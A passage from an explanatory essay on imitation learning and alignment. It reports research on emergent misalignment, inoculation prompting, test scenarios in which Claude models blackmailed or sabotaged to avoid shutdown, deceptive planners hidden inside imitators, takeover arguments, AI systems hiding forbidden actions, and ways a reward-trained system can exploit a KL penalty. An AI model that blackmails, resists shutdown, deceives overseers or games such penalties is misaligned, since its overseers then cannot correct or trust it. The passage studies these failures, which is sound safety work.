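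The researchers suspect that part of the problem was the quality of the teacher's refusals. About a third discussed a sensitive subject carefully, without giving dangerous details. A small student may learn from these to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed such answers from the training data, two of the three students became safer than they were before any distillation, though all three still lost some mathematical ability.

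## Does teaching the reasons along with the behaviour make the copy safer?

Developers have tried to make copying safer by putting reasons into the training data. They can state a purpose in the request, include an explanation in the answer, or write separate documents about how the model should behave and why. These stated reasons may differ from what produced the expert's action, just as a copied chain of thought may not describe how the student reached its answer.

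### The same code with a different request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on answers to programming requests. The answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The trained models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

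They also trained models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. These models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests, and neither did models trained on secure code.

Behavioural cloning raises the probability of an action in a given situation. Here the same actions appeared in different situations. Betley and colleagues suggested that a harmless purpose explains the security hole without assuming bad intentions. Without that purpose, malice is a natural explanation, and a model that learns to act like a malicious assistant will also do so when nobody has asked for code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites later work by Wang and colleagues, who argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution for the network than misbehaving only in code, and that it fits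 the training data better.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly among the largest. In another study it cites, the harmless purpose reduced the misalignment without removing it.

Stating a harmless purpose can also hide the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the educational requests and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that message. The stated purpose had partly become a cue for bad behaviour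 in GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turns the effect of a stated purpose into a training method. The developer trains the model on examples that include a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English.

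Their explanation is that the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely. It might raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.8, for example. Training then does little to change how the model speaks in general. The capitals are still unlikely under the instruction, so the model learns those.

The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples, and the trained model rarely gave misaligned answers without that instruction, though it still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

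The stated reason doesn't have to be true to help. Tan and colleagues trained one model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned on other subjects. These tastes aren't malicious, but telling the model during training that it was malicious also reduced this misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model had treated the odd tastes as a sign of bad intentions.

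Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which draw out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to leave less of it afterwards. This fits the explanation based on surprise. It also means a developer can compare many instructions with little computation before training on any of them. But the right instruction can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to draw out bad medical advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings to find a better one, which told the model to play a villainous advisor.

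### What happens to the unwanted trait

A model trained in this way may keep the trait and show it only when something reminds it of the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing 90 harmless questions, each answered as Adolf Hitler would have, with 3,000 ordinary examples. For instance, the answer to a question about a favourite composer is Wagner. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90.

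The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models claimed to be Hitler no more than 1% of the time without any instruction, but nearly every time with this one. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which suggests that the instruction's wording mattered more than its meaning, although the results varied greatly between training runs.

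Another of their experiments directly compares training on answers with and without the reasoning. A model followed an instruction to give wrong answers to trivia questions and wrote out its reasoning. One student learned from the reasoning and the answers, and another from the answers alone. The student that also learned the reasoning was less misaligned when the test included the instruction or something like it, though some misalignment remained. Misalignment was also lower when the student had written the answers itself. GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time when it received the exact instruction again, compared with 21.6% after training on answers from Qwen3-32B.

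In these experiments, the added reason mostly limited the harm from bad examples. Developers would also like reasons to make good examples more effective.

### Explaining a refusal

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to teach its Claude models the reasons along with the behaviour. Earlier tests had put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Across three such tests, which offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time.

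The researchers first had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on those. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed Claude declining an offer very similar to the ones in the test.

They then gave Claude extra instructions for writing the responses, telling it to be honest and open, admit uncertainty, and leave important decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training. Claude behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it said more about why. In one of the original responses, a model that inspects ships' propellers discussed the dangers of a rival system at length, then briefly rejected sabotage. In one of the new responses, a model that could have falsified performance data first went through its obligations, then planned to object openly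 to how people were using the data. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

In their most efficient dataset, Claude advised users instead of facing a dilemma itself. A user asked about a situation in which breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asked whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declined to pick a number and suggested ways to speed up the approvals.

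| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset matched one 28 times its size, although the larger dataset was much more like the test. None of the models used a hidden chain of thought in these datasets, so "reasoning" here means the explanation Claude gives the user.

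The training sets behind the 15% and 3% results differ in more than the amount of explanation. The first contained Claude's ordinary responses, so training on it taught the model little new behaviour. The second contained responses Claude wrote with better instructions, which gave the student a better example to copy. The improvement might come from copying these more scrupulous responses, whether or not the student used the reasons in them.

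The advice experiments support the same conclusion. To make this dataset, Claude wrote a first answer to each user and then rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a published account of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. The first answers were also advice about ethical problems, written with instructions to follow the constitution, so nearly all of the improvement came from the quality of the particular answers rather than the general kind of advice.

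### Checking beyond the test

A model trained on situations that resemble a test may do well on the test without being much safer, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the scores for blackmail and sabotage but did little to improve the audit results. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, ahead of one trained on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas.

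Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on situations like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so they don't know how well the methods work at larger scales. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that neither the dilemmas nor the audit covers, and they don't fully understand why the methods work.

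### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the reasons without any demonstrations. They trained models on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories in which an AI behaves well. They then gave the models ordinary training on conversations. A large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

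The idea behind the stories was that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. A dramatic email about a shutdown may look like the opening of such a story. In one test that supports this idea, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the research sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude. The model had apparently learned how Claude behaves more thoroughly than how AI systems should behave in general.

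Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, with narration showing how the character set boundaries or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents lowered the rates of misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emotional detail mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

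Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about their values and blackmailed less often, which suggests they were acting on it and had not just memorised it. The improvement also survived further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Another group later tested what happens when the training that follows is less favourable.

### A charter or a profit

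In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied the same approach in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Midtraining is extra training on documents, done after a model's original training on text and before its training as an assistant. The researchers trained some models on documents about AI clerks who follow a charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text.

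Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three trips that week, and has any special skill the voyage requires. Among qualifying crews, the one with the fewest trips that year goes first, and further rules settle ties. The charter never mentions cost.

All the models then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In one, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest is the only one skilled enough, and it is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next. The demonstration names Kest and gives no reason. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the charter and profit led to different choices.

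They also trained versions in which 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, showed the motives in conflict and resolved the conflict in favour of one. The table gives the results for their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after training on 190 million tokens of documents. The remaining choices went to other crews or were unreadable.

| Documents about | Demonstrations | Chose by charter | Chose by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
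| The charter | All fit both motives | 90% | 7% |
| The charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated subjects | All fit both motives | 37% | 55% |
| Unrelated subjects | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated subjects | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 9% |

When the demonstrations fitted both motives, the documents determined which one the model learned. This is encouraging if actions alone can't show why the expert acted. But a small number of contrary examples undid most of the effect of the charter documents. With 2% of the demonstrations favouring profit, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a model trained without them. The profit documents were harder to override. With 2% of the demonstrations favouring the charter, the model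 still chose by profit slightly more often than by the charter.

The model isn't necessarily wrong to change its conclusion about the expert's motive after 164 contrary examples. Profit explains all 8,192 demonstrations, while the charter explains only 8,028. Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that the expert follows the charter, which is odds of 9 to 1, and thinks each contrary example is twice as likely to come from an expert who wants profit. After four such examples, the odds are 16 to 9 in favour of profit. On this view, the documents gave the model an initial guess about the expert's motive, and the demonstrations corrected it.

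A developer who writes down a model's principles usually wants them to hold even if some of the demonstrations are bad, because large sets of training data nearly always contain mistakes. Baines and colleagues also found that the 2% of contrary examples made the model more sensitive to price. Before, the model chose the charter's crew however much more that crew cost, but afterwards it did so less often as the price difference grew.

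Talking to the model would not have revealed the change. The researchers compared two models trained on the charter documents, one with the 2% of contrary examples and one without. Both could recall the charter's rules about equally well, and both recited them when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to put a rule ahead of profit in other settings, such as following a fairness policy when choosing a supplier even though another supplier was cheaper. They differed sharply only when they had to assign crews.

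### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers write down principles mainly for situations they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested such situations by leaving two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew out of the demonstrations. One was the limit of three trips a week, and the other gave priority in certain ties to the crew with more deferrals that quarter. The documents covered both rules, and this time every demonstration followed the charter.

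All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents about the charter. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, reading the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. The models still often broke rules that they could explain.

Much of this help came from worked examples in the documents. About half of the documents described a clerk working through a particular case, such as by comparing four crews' records to settle a tie, and the rest discussed the rules in general terms. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with more general discussion.

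A further experiment with Gemma 3 12B removed the worked examples of every rule from the documents, then used the demonstrations that fitted both motives. The model chose according to the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the original documents and 22% with unrelated text. Part of the apparent effect of teaching principles therefore came from the worked examples in the documents.

Reminding a model of the charter by name during the test didn't help much either. Of the reminders the researchers tried on Gemma 3 27B, only one that spelled out the rules made it follow the charter noticeably more often.

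The results were also weaker with reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded models for correct choices on voyages where both motives led to the same choice. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, one that had read about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than a control model, and both mostly chose by profit. When they did, the model that had read about the charter sometimes quoted it word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

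A second invented setting gave a similar result. Models read about Python 4, a fictional programming language that ends every line with two semicolons and has a third truth value called Perhaps. Training on programs that used half of the special rules made the models better at those rules and worse at the other half.

Baines and colleagues trained only one model for most of these comparisons, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the study. The difference between their setting and Anthropic's probably matters too. Claude already knew a great deal about why blackmail is wrong, so training only had to make it act on that knowledge. In Baines and colleagues' setting, the model had to work out that a crew with more deferrals should go first, and general ethical knowledge doesn't help with that.

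The two projects also differed in that Anthropic's best datasets included the explanation in the response the model learned to produce, while the crew demonstrations gave only a name. Baines and colleagues tried adding short remarks to the demonstrations, such as that the clerk had preserved the charter's order of precedence, and found no strong effect. But such remarks don't show how the clerk used the rules to choose the crew.

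### Deliberative alignment

In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that does show how to get from a rule to an answer. They called it deliberative alignment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe its steps:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and labels each with a category, such as violence or privacy.
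2. A model that is good at reasoning receives a request along with the written safety policy for its category. It writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. The developer removes the policy from the record, and uses another model to discard poor responses.
4. The student learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.
5. In many cases, the student then has reinforcement learning, with another model scoring its answers.

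The student is never given the policy, so it has to learn which rules apply to a request and what they require. This removes the need to include a long policy in every conversation, and the risk that the model will overlook part of it.

The student may not need elaborate reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning. If that result holds, the student may be learning to stop and consider whether a request is harmful, and the details of the argument may matter less.

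Pathmanathan and Huang studied what happens when the student is weaker than the model that writes the reasoning. Their teachers had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and their students 0.5 to 14 billion. The larger teachers gave safer answers to the training requests, but they didn't always produce safer students. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher's reasoning.

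The students also remained inconsistent. The researchers had them answer each harmful request eight times. For a large share of the requests where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight answers were safe. The students usually wrote some safety reasoning before their unsafe answers too, so learning to reason about safety did not guarantee a safe answer.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with its base model, the same model before safety training. The average KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities was lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so the student behaved more like the base model when it gave unsafe answers. Its internal activations at the end of an unsafe answer were also closer to the base model's. This is some evidence that the training added new reasoning without replacing older habits. But a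 base model that seldom refuses will differ most from a student that is refusing, so the comparison alone can't show that the old habits caused the unsafe answers.

This difference can be used to choose safer answers. The researchers had each student write eight answers and kept the one whose activations were least like the base model's. On three tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on average. Choosing one of the eight at random had almost no effect. The method also worked on students that were later trained with reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the old habits either. Its main drawbacks are the extra computation and somewhat lower scores on general tests.

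### What explains the gains?

Training on reasons often made models safer than training on actions alone, but several things could have caused this. The model might have understood the reasons and used them to work out what to do. It might have had better examples to copy. Or the training might have changed what the model expects an AI like itself to do, as an actor plays every scene differently after learning that the character is honest.

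A change in the model's expectations fits the widest range of results. It would explain why stories about pleasant conversations reduced blackmail and why Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name. It would also explain why a false instruction about being evil can protect a model from bad examples, because the examples then need not imply that the model is bad. None of these results requires the model to follow an argument. The charter documents also seem to have worked by giving the model an expectation about the clerk, which a few demonstrations could overturn.

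Better examples also account for a large part of the gains. Rewriting the advice made the difference between 19% and about 1%, though all the advice was about ethical problems. Variety helped even when it had nothing to do with reasons. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions at the start of the reinforcement learning conversations and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. The model's behaviour in the ethical dilemmas then improved faster. In another, they trained the model to respond well even after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same kind of response without the instruction.

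The best evidence for understanding is that giving advice to other people improved Claude's own conduct when it was using tools and nobody had asked for advice. Memorising good responses to blackmail scenarios would not explain this, but coming to expect its character to be thoughtful and honest might. The rules that nobody demonstrated are a more demanding test, because a model has to use what it has read to find a particular answer. The models passed it only partly, and did worse when the documents contained no worked examples. Researchers could separate the explanations by training a model on good responses whose reasons are equally long and well written but don't support the action. If these worked just as well, as the swapped search traces did in the maze experiments, understanding the argument could not be the cause.

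Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. His team's response includes examining models' activations directly, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

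## Can copying stay safe as systems become far more capable?

Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour along with the behaviour itself made it safer in many tests, but not reliable. Unreliable behaviour matters more in a system that can do more harm. Some researchers still expect imitation to avoid the worst outcomes at any level of ability, as long as the experts being imitated are human.

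### Copying people who never took over

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a bad imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced system should imitate people better than that, because its training rewards only accurate imitation.

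Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems that developers train by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods and to be as competent as possible, whether or not a person would act the same way. They want regulators to restrict such planners and treat imitators more leniently.

The argument covers only extinction and total control. An imitator could still lie or commit fraud, as some people do. The argument is also weak on control, because nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do with that ability. Some would probably use it. An imitator might be safe only because it is about as weak as a person, which it would no longer be if it ran a thousand times faster or in a million copies. The argument is stronger on extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule over.

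### Planning better than people do

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an imitator will learn to plan in the wrong way. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible system that copies their decisions well has probably learned some kind of planning too, though not exactly the human kind. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns a version without that limit because it is simpler to describe. The imitator might then pursue an ordinary goal by extreme means. Krueger is quite uncertain how serious the problem is, and notes that such mistakes may be harmless.

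Cohen and Hutter reply that the human record would quickly rule out such a planner. Suppose the program for unlimited planning is 10 bits shorter than the program for human planning. A learner that prefers short programs might start out favouring the unlimited program by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But if each recorded decision has a probability of 0.5 under the human program and 0.01 under the unlimited one, each decision shifts the odds towards the human program by a factor of 50. After two decisions, the human program is ahead by about 2.4 to 1.

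This works only if the record contains decisions on which the two programs differ. Cohen and Hutter think they would differ on nearly any decision, because an unlimited planner would take over the world to make sure it reached its goal. People don't do this, even when they spend hours on the wording of a paper. The imitator might still plan like a person in most situations and without limits in a few, but they consider this explanation of the data too complicated for a good learner to prefer.

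When Cohen made a similar point in an earlier discussion, Krueger thought it was a very good argument but not clearly decisive. He suggested that a neural network may learn in jumps, and could learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on planning. That would make the imitator dangerous for a while during training, especially if it could already act in the world, as DAgger requires.

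### A planner hidden inside the imitator

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. They were writing about reinforcement learning and claimed only that this could happen. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators. In their version, training produces a planner with its own goal inside the network. The planner works out that it is part of a program in training, and that any departure from what a person would do will change its weights. It therefore makes the network imitate people well until the developers deploy it, and then acts on its own goal. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest imitator's.

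Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, a planner would arise inside an imitator only because it helped to predict people. To do that, it must understand the computation up to the next prediction, but it need not believe that a later deployment will happen or care about one. Second, the planner could not protect itself from training. Another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the planner's only useful role during training is to let that answer through. A component that always let the answer through would work just as well, so training would tend to replace the planner or reuse its weights to improve the predictions.

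They admit that the second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The first reply seems less convincing for language models than for a network that learns only to steer, because internet text includes many descriptions of how developers train, test and deploy language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, though those models have usually had reinforcement learning as well. This evidence shows that a network can acquire the beliefs a deceptive planner would need, but not that imitation alone would give it a goal to hide.

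The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person doing mathematics or planning must contain the ability to do those things. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the planning part then identifies gaining control over people as the best way to reach its goal.

They answer that a planning routine only turns a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects into a plan, which has no effect unless something carries it out. Suppose an imitator is predicting how a manager would set up a computer factory, and its planning routine produces a series of emails and payments. The imitator outputs what it expects the manager to do, so it will send one of these emails only if it expects the manager to send it. Leela's chess network does something similar when its look-ahead finds a winning sacrifice but its last layers choose a quiet move.

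### When the expert is stronger than any person

The argument from history doesn't apply if the expert is a powerful AI system. People have left a record thousands of years long, but a new AI system may have existed for only a few months.

Suppose the system has completed 10,000 recorded tasks without causing a disaster. If disasters happened independently in 3 tasks out of every 10,000, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time. The record is good evidence only against disaster rates higher than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a copy that performed a million tasks a day would cause 300 disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves no better when it detects a test, and that someone would recognise a disaster.

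Recognising one may be difficult. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of a program for solving Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send signals to mobile phones. A program written by a human probably contains nothing so far beyond human skill, but people can't assume this about one written by a much more capable system. An accurate imitator of that system would learn to write such programs too. It might also inherit traits that no single demonstration reveals, as the students of owl-loving teachers did.

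### Building a stronger expert out of people

Iterated distillation and amplification, the full name of Christiano's proposal, is an attempt to create an expert that is stronger than a person but that people still have reason to trust. It works in rounds:

1. Developers train a model to imitate a person answering questions within a limited time, such as a day.
2. They give the person many copies of the model as assistants. She divides a hard question into easier ones, hands these to the copies, and combines the answers. This is amplification, because the team can answer questions that she could not answer alone.
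3. They train a new model to give the team's answers directly, without dividing up the question. This is distillation.
4. They give the person copies of the new model and repeat steps 2 and 3.

If the person had ten assistants and each imitation were perfect, the first team would do the work of 11 people. In the next round, each of the ten assistants would match that team, so the new team would do the work of 111 people, and the one after that 1,111. If the team were deciding whether to build a dam, an early assistant might look up the rainfall in one valley, while a later one might produce the whole flood forecast.

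Christiano compares this to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. A search uses AlphaGo's network to find better moves, and the network then learns to imitate the results, as Leela's did. Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who won, which gives the program an outside standard. A team of people and assistants has only its own judgement for most questions.

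Yudkowsky also doubts that the team would be as trustworthy as its members. If each assistant sees only a small piece of the problem, perhaps none of them understands what the team as a whole is doing. A roomful of kind and honest clerks could carry out the steps of a harmful computer program by hand without knowing it. Christiano replies that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, which might include searching through many possible answers for the one the person will approve of most. He wants to begin with weak models that do no such optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. Whether this can work depends on whether people can divide difficult thinking into small enough pieces, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

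### How small errors add up

Yudkowsky likes that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person. He objects that the imitation won't be exact, and that what it preserves depends on the kind of error. If the copy behaved just like Christiano but were slightly less intelligent, it would probably still be safe. But if it only had to produce output numerically close to his, a clever and hostile system could hide something harmful in the small difference. If it only had to fool a human judge, it could do any harm the judge wouldn't notice.

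He also thinks that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats Shūsaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. A system that can imitate people almost perfectly might therefore be dangerously powerful before the first round begins.

Christiano agrees that exact imitation isn't realistic, as he had already argued with the block-stacking robot. He hopes the errors will make the model less competent without giving it harmful aims. Two kinds of check are meant to ensure this. In the first, which he calls informed oversight, the stronger team examines the weaker model's actions, with some access to how the model produced them. The second is a search for situations in which the model would behave especially badly, or for a proof that there are none. Christiano wrote that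 he would largely give up on the approach if either check proved impossible. Yudkowsky did not see how to make all the parts work at once.

Even small risks matter when the process has many rounds. If each round independently preserves a property such as honesty with probability p, the property survives n rounds with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of preserving the property in one round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
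|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Checks can make a large difference. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of success, a test catches nine out of ten failures, and the developers repeat any round that fails the test. Only about one accepted round in 1,000 is then a failure, and the chance of completing 20 rounds without accepting a failed one rises from 82% to 98%. But the models become more capable each round, so a test that works in the first round may miss most failures in the twentieth.

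The rounds may not be independent either, because a flaw in the training method could affect all of them. The property might then be lost in the first round or never. In the experiments where models learned from one another over several generations, hidden traits mostly faded or held steady. This is reassuring for harmful traits, but a developer would not want honesty to fade.

### An imitator that asks for help

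Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts only when it is confident about what the expert would do. It starts with a list of candidate policies that the expert might be following, and updates the probability of each one whenever it sees the expert act. A candidate counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every candidate ranked above it. The developer chooses α, which should be very small. The imitator then takes each action a with probability

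min π(a | everything so far), over all plausible candidates π,

and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the expert.

The table shows how this might work for a driver who can either brake or keep going, with two plausible candidates.

| Situation | Candidate 1 (brake / keep going) | Candidate 2 (brake / keep going) | Imitator brakes | Imitator keeps going | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
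| Familiar | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the expert's real policy is one of the plausible candidates, the lowest probability any candidate assigns to an action can't be higher than the expert's own. The imitator therefore never chooses an action by itself more often than the expert would.

Let w be the probability that the imitator gives the expert's real policy at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the real policy remains plausible forever with probability at least

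1 − α / w.

They also prove a limit on asking. If there are A possible actions and the imitator asks with probability q at each step, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

A × (24 / w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite, so the imitator has to ask less and less often. But the limit can be enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the real policy remains plausible with probability at least 99%, and the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. An imitator that asked 10% of the time would add only 0.001 to the sum at each step, so it could continue for 4.8 × 10¹⁸ steps without exceeding the limit.

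It did much better in a small simulation with about half a million candidate policies. The expert worked for a travel agency and recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. Clients would leave if it became clear that the recommendations didn't match their tastes, but no client left in any of the 20 runs.

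The most important result for safety is that events the expert would almost never cause remain unlikely when the imitator is in charge. When the imitator asks the expert with probability q, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + q) times what it would be with the expert alone. If q never exceeds 1%, any series of 100 actions is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. A disaster that the expert had a one-in-a-million chance of causing would then have a probability of at most about 2.7 in a million. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general limit that doesn't require q to be small at every step. This limit also falls to zero as the expert's probability does, but much more slowly.

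These results hold even if the world never resets, so they apply where mistakes can't be undone. Only the result about disasters needs an assumption about how the world works, which is that the world and the expert respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. The other conditions are harder to meet. The expert's real policy has to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. The developer has to choose α well below w without knowing w. Considering a large enough list of policies would take far too much computation. Someone also has to be available to answer.

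The last condition is a particular problem when the expert is a powerful AI system. A developer who copies the system to avoid running it would have to keep it running to answer questions. If its answers are unsafe, the imitator will learn those too.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers also use imitators to restrain other systems. They train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from exploiting flaws in the reward with behaviour that people would never show.

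Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this may not be enough. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain dangerous action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. The imitator is still a good copy, with a forward KL divergence of about 0.01. If a new system trained for reward also takes the action 1% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, so it incurs no penalty even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

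The system can also make rare behaviour common while diverging only modestly from the imitator. If the imitator would do something once in 22,000 cases, making it certain adds log(22,000), or about 10 nats, of KL divergence. If the behaviour then continues naturally, this increase happens only once.

Cohen and colleagues prove that something like this is always possible when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation and prefers short ones. For each explanation of the person's behaviour, there is another that agrees with it until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. As with the hypothesis that someone means quus by "plus", the record can't refute it. If the second explanation is 30 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the probability of the first, and no amount of data from before the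 event lowers that share. The system trained for reward can wait for the event and then act as the second explanation predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator is about 30 × 0.69, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

More training data helps very little. It makes some events familiar, but simple new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

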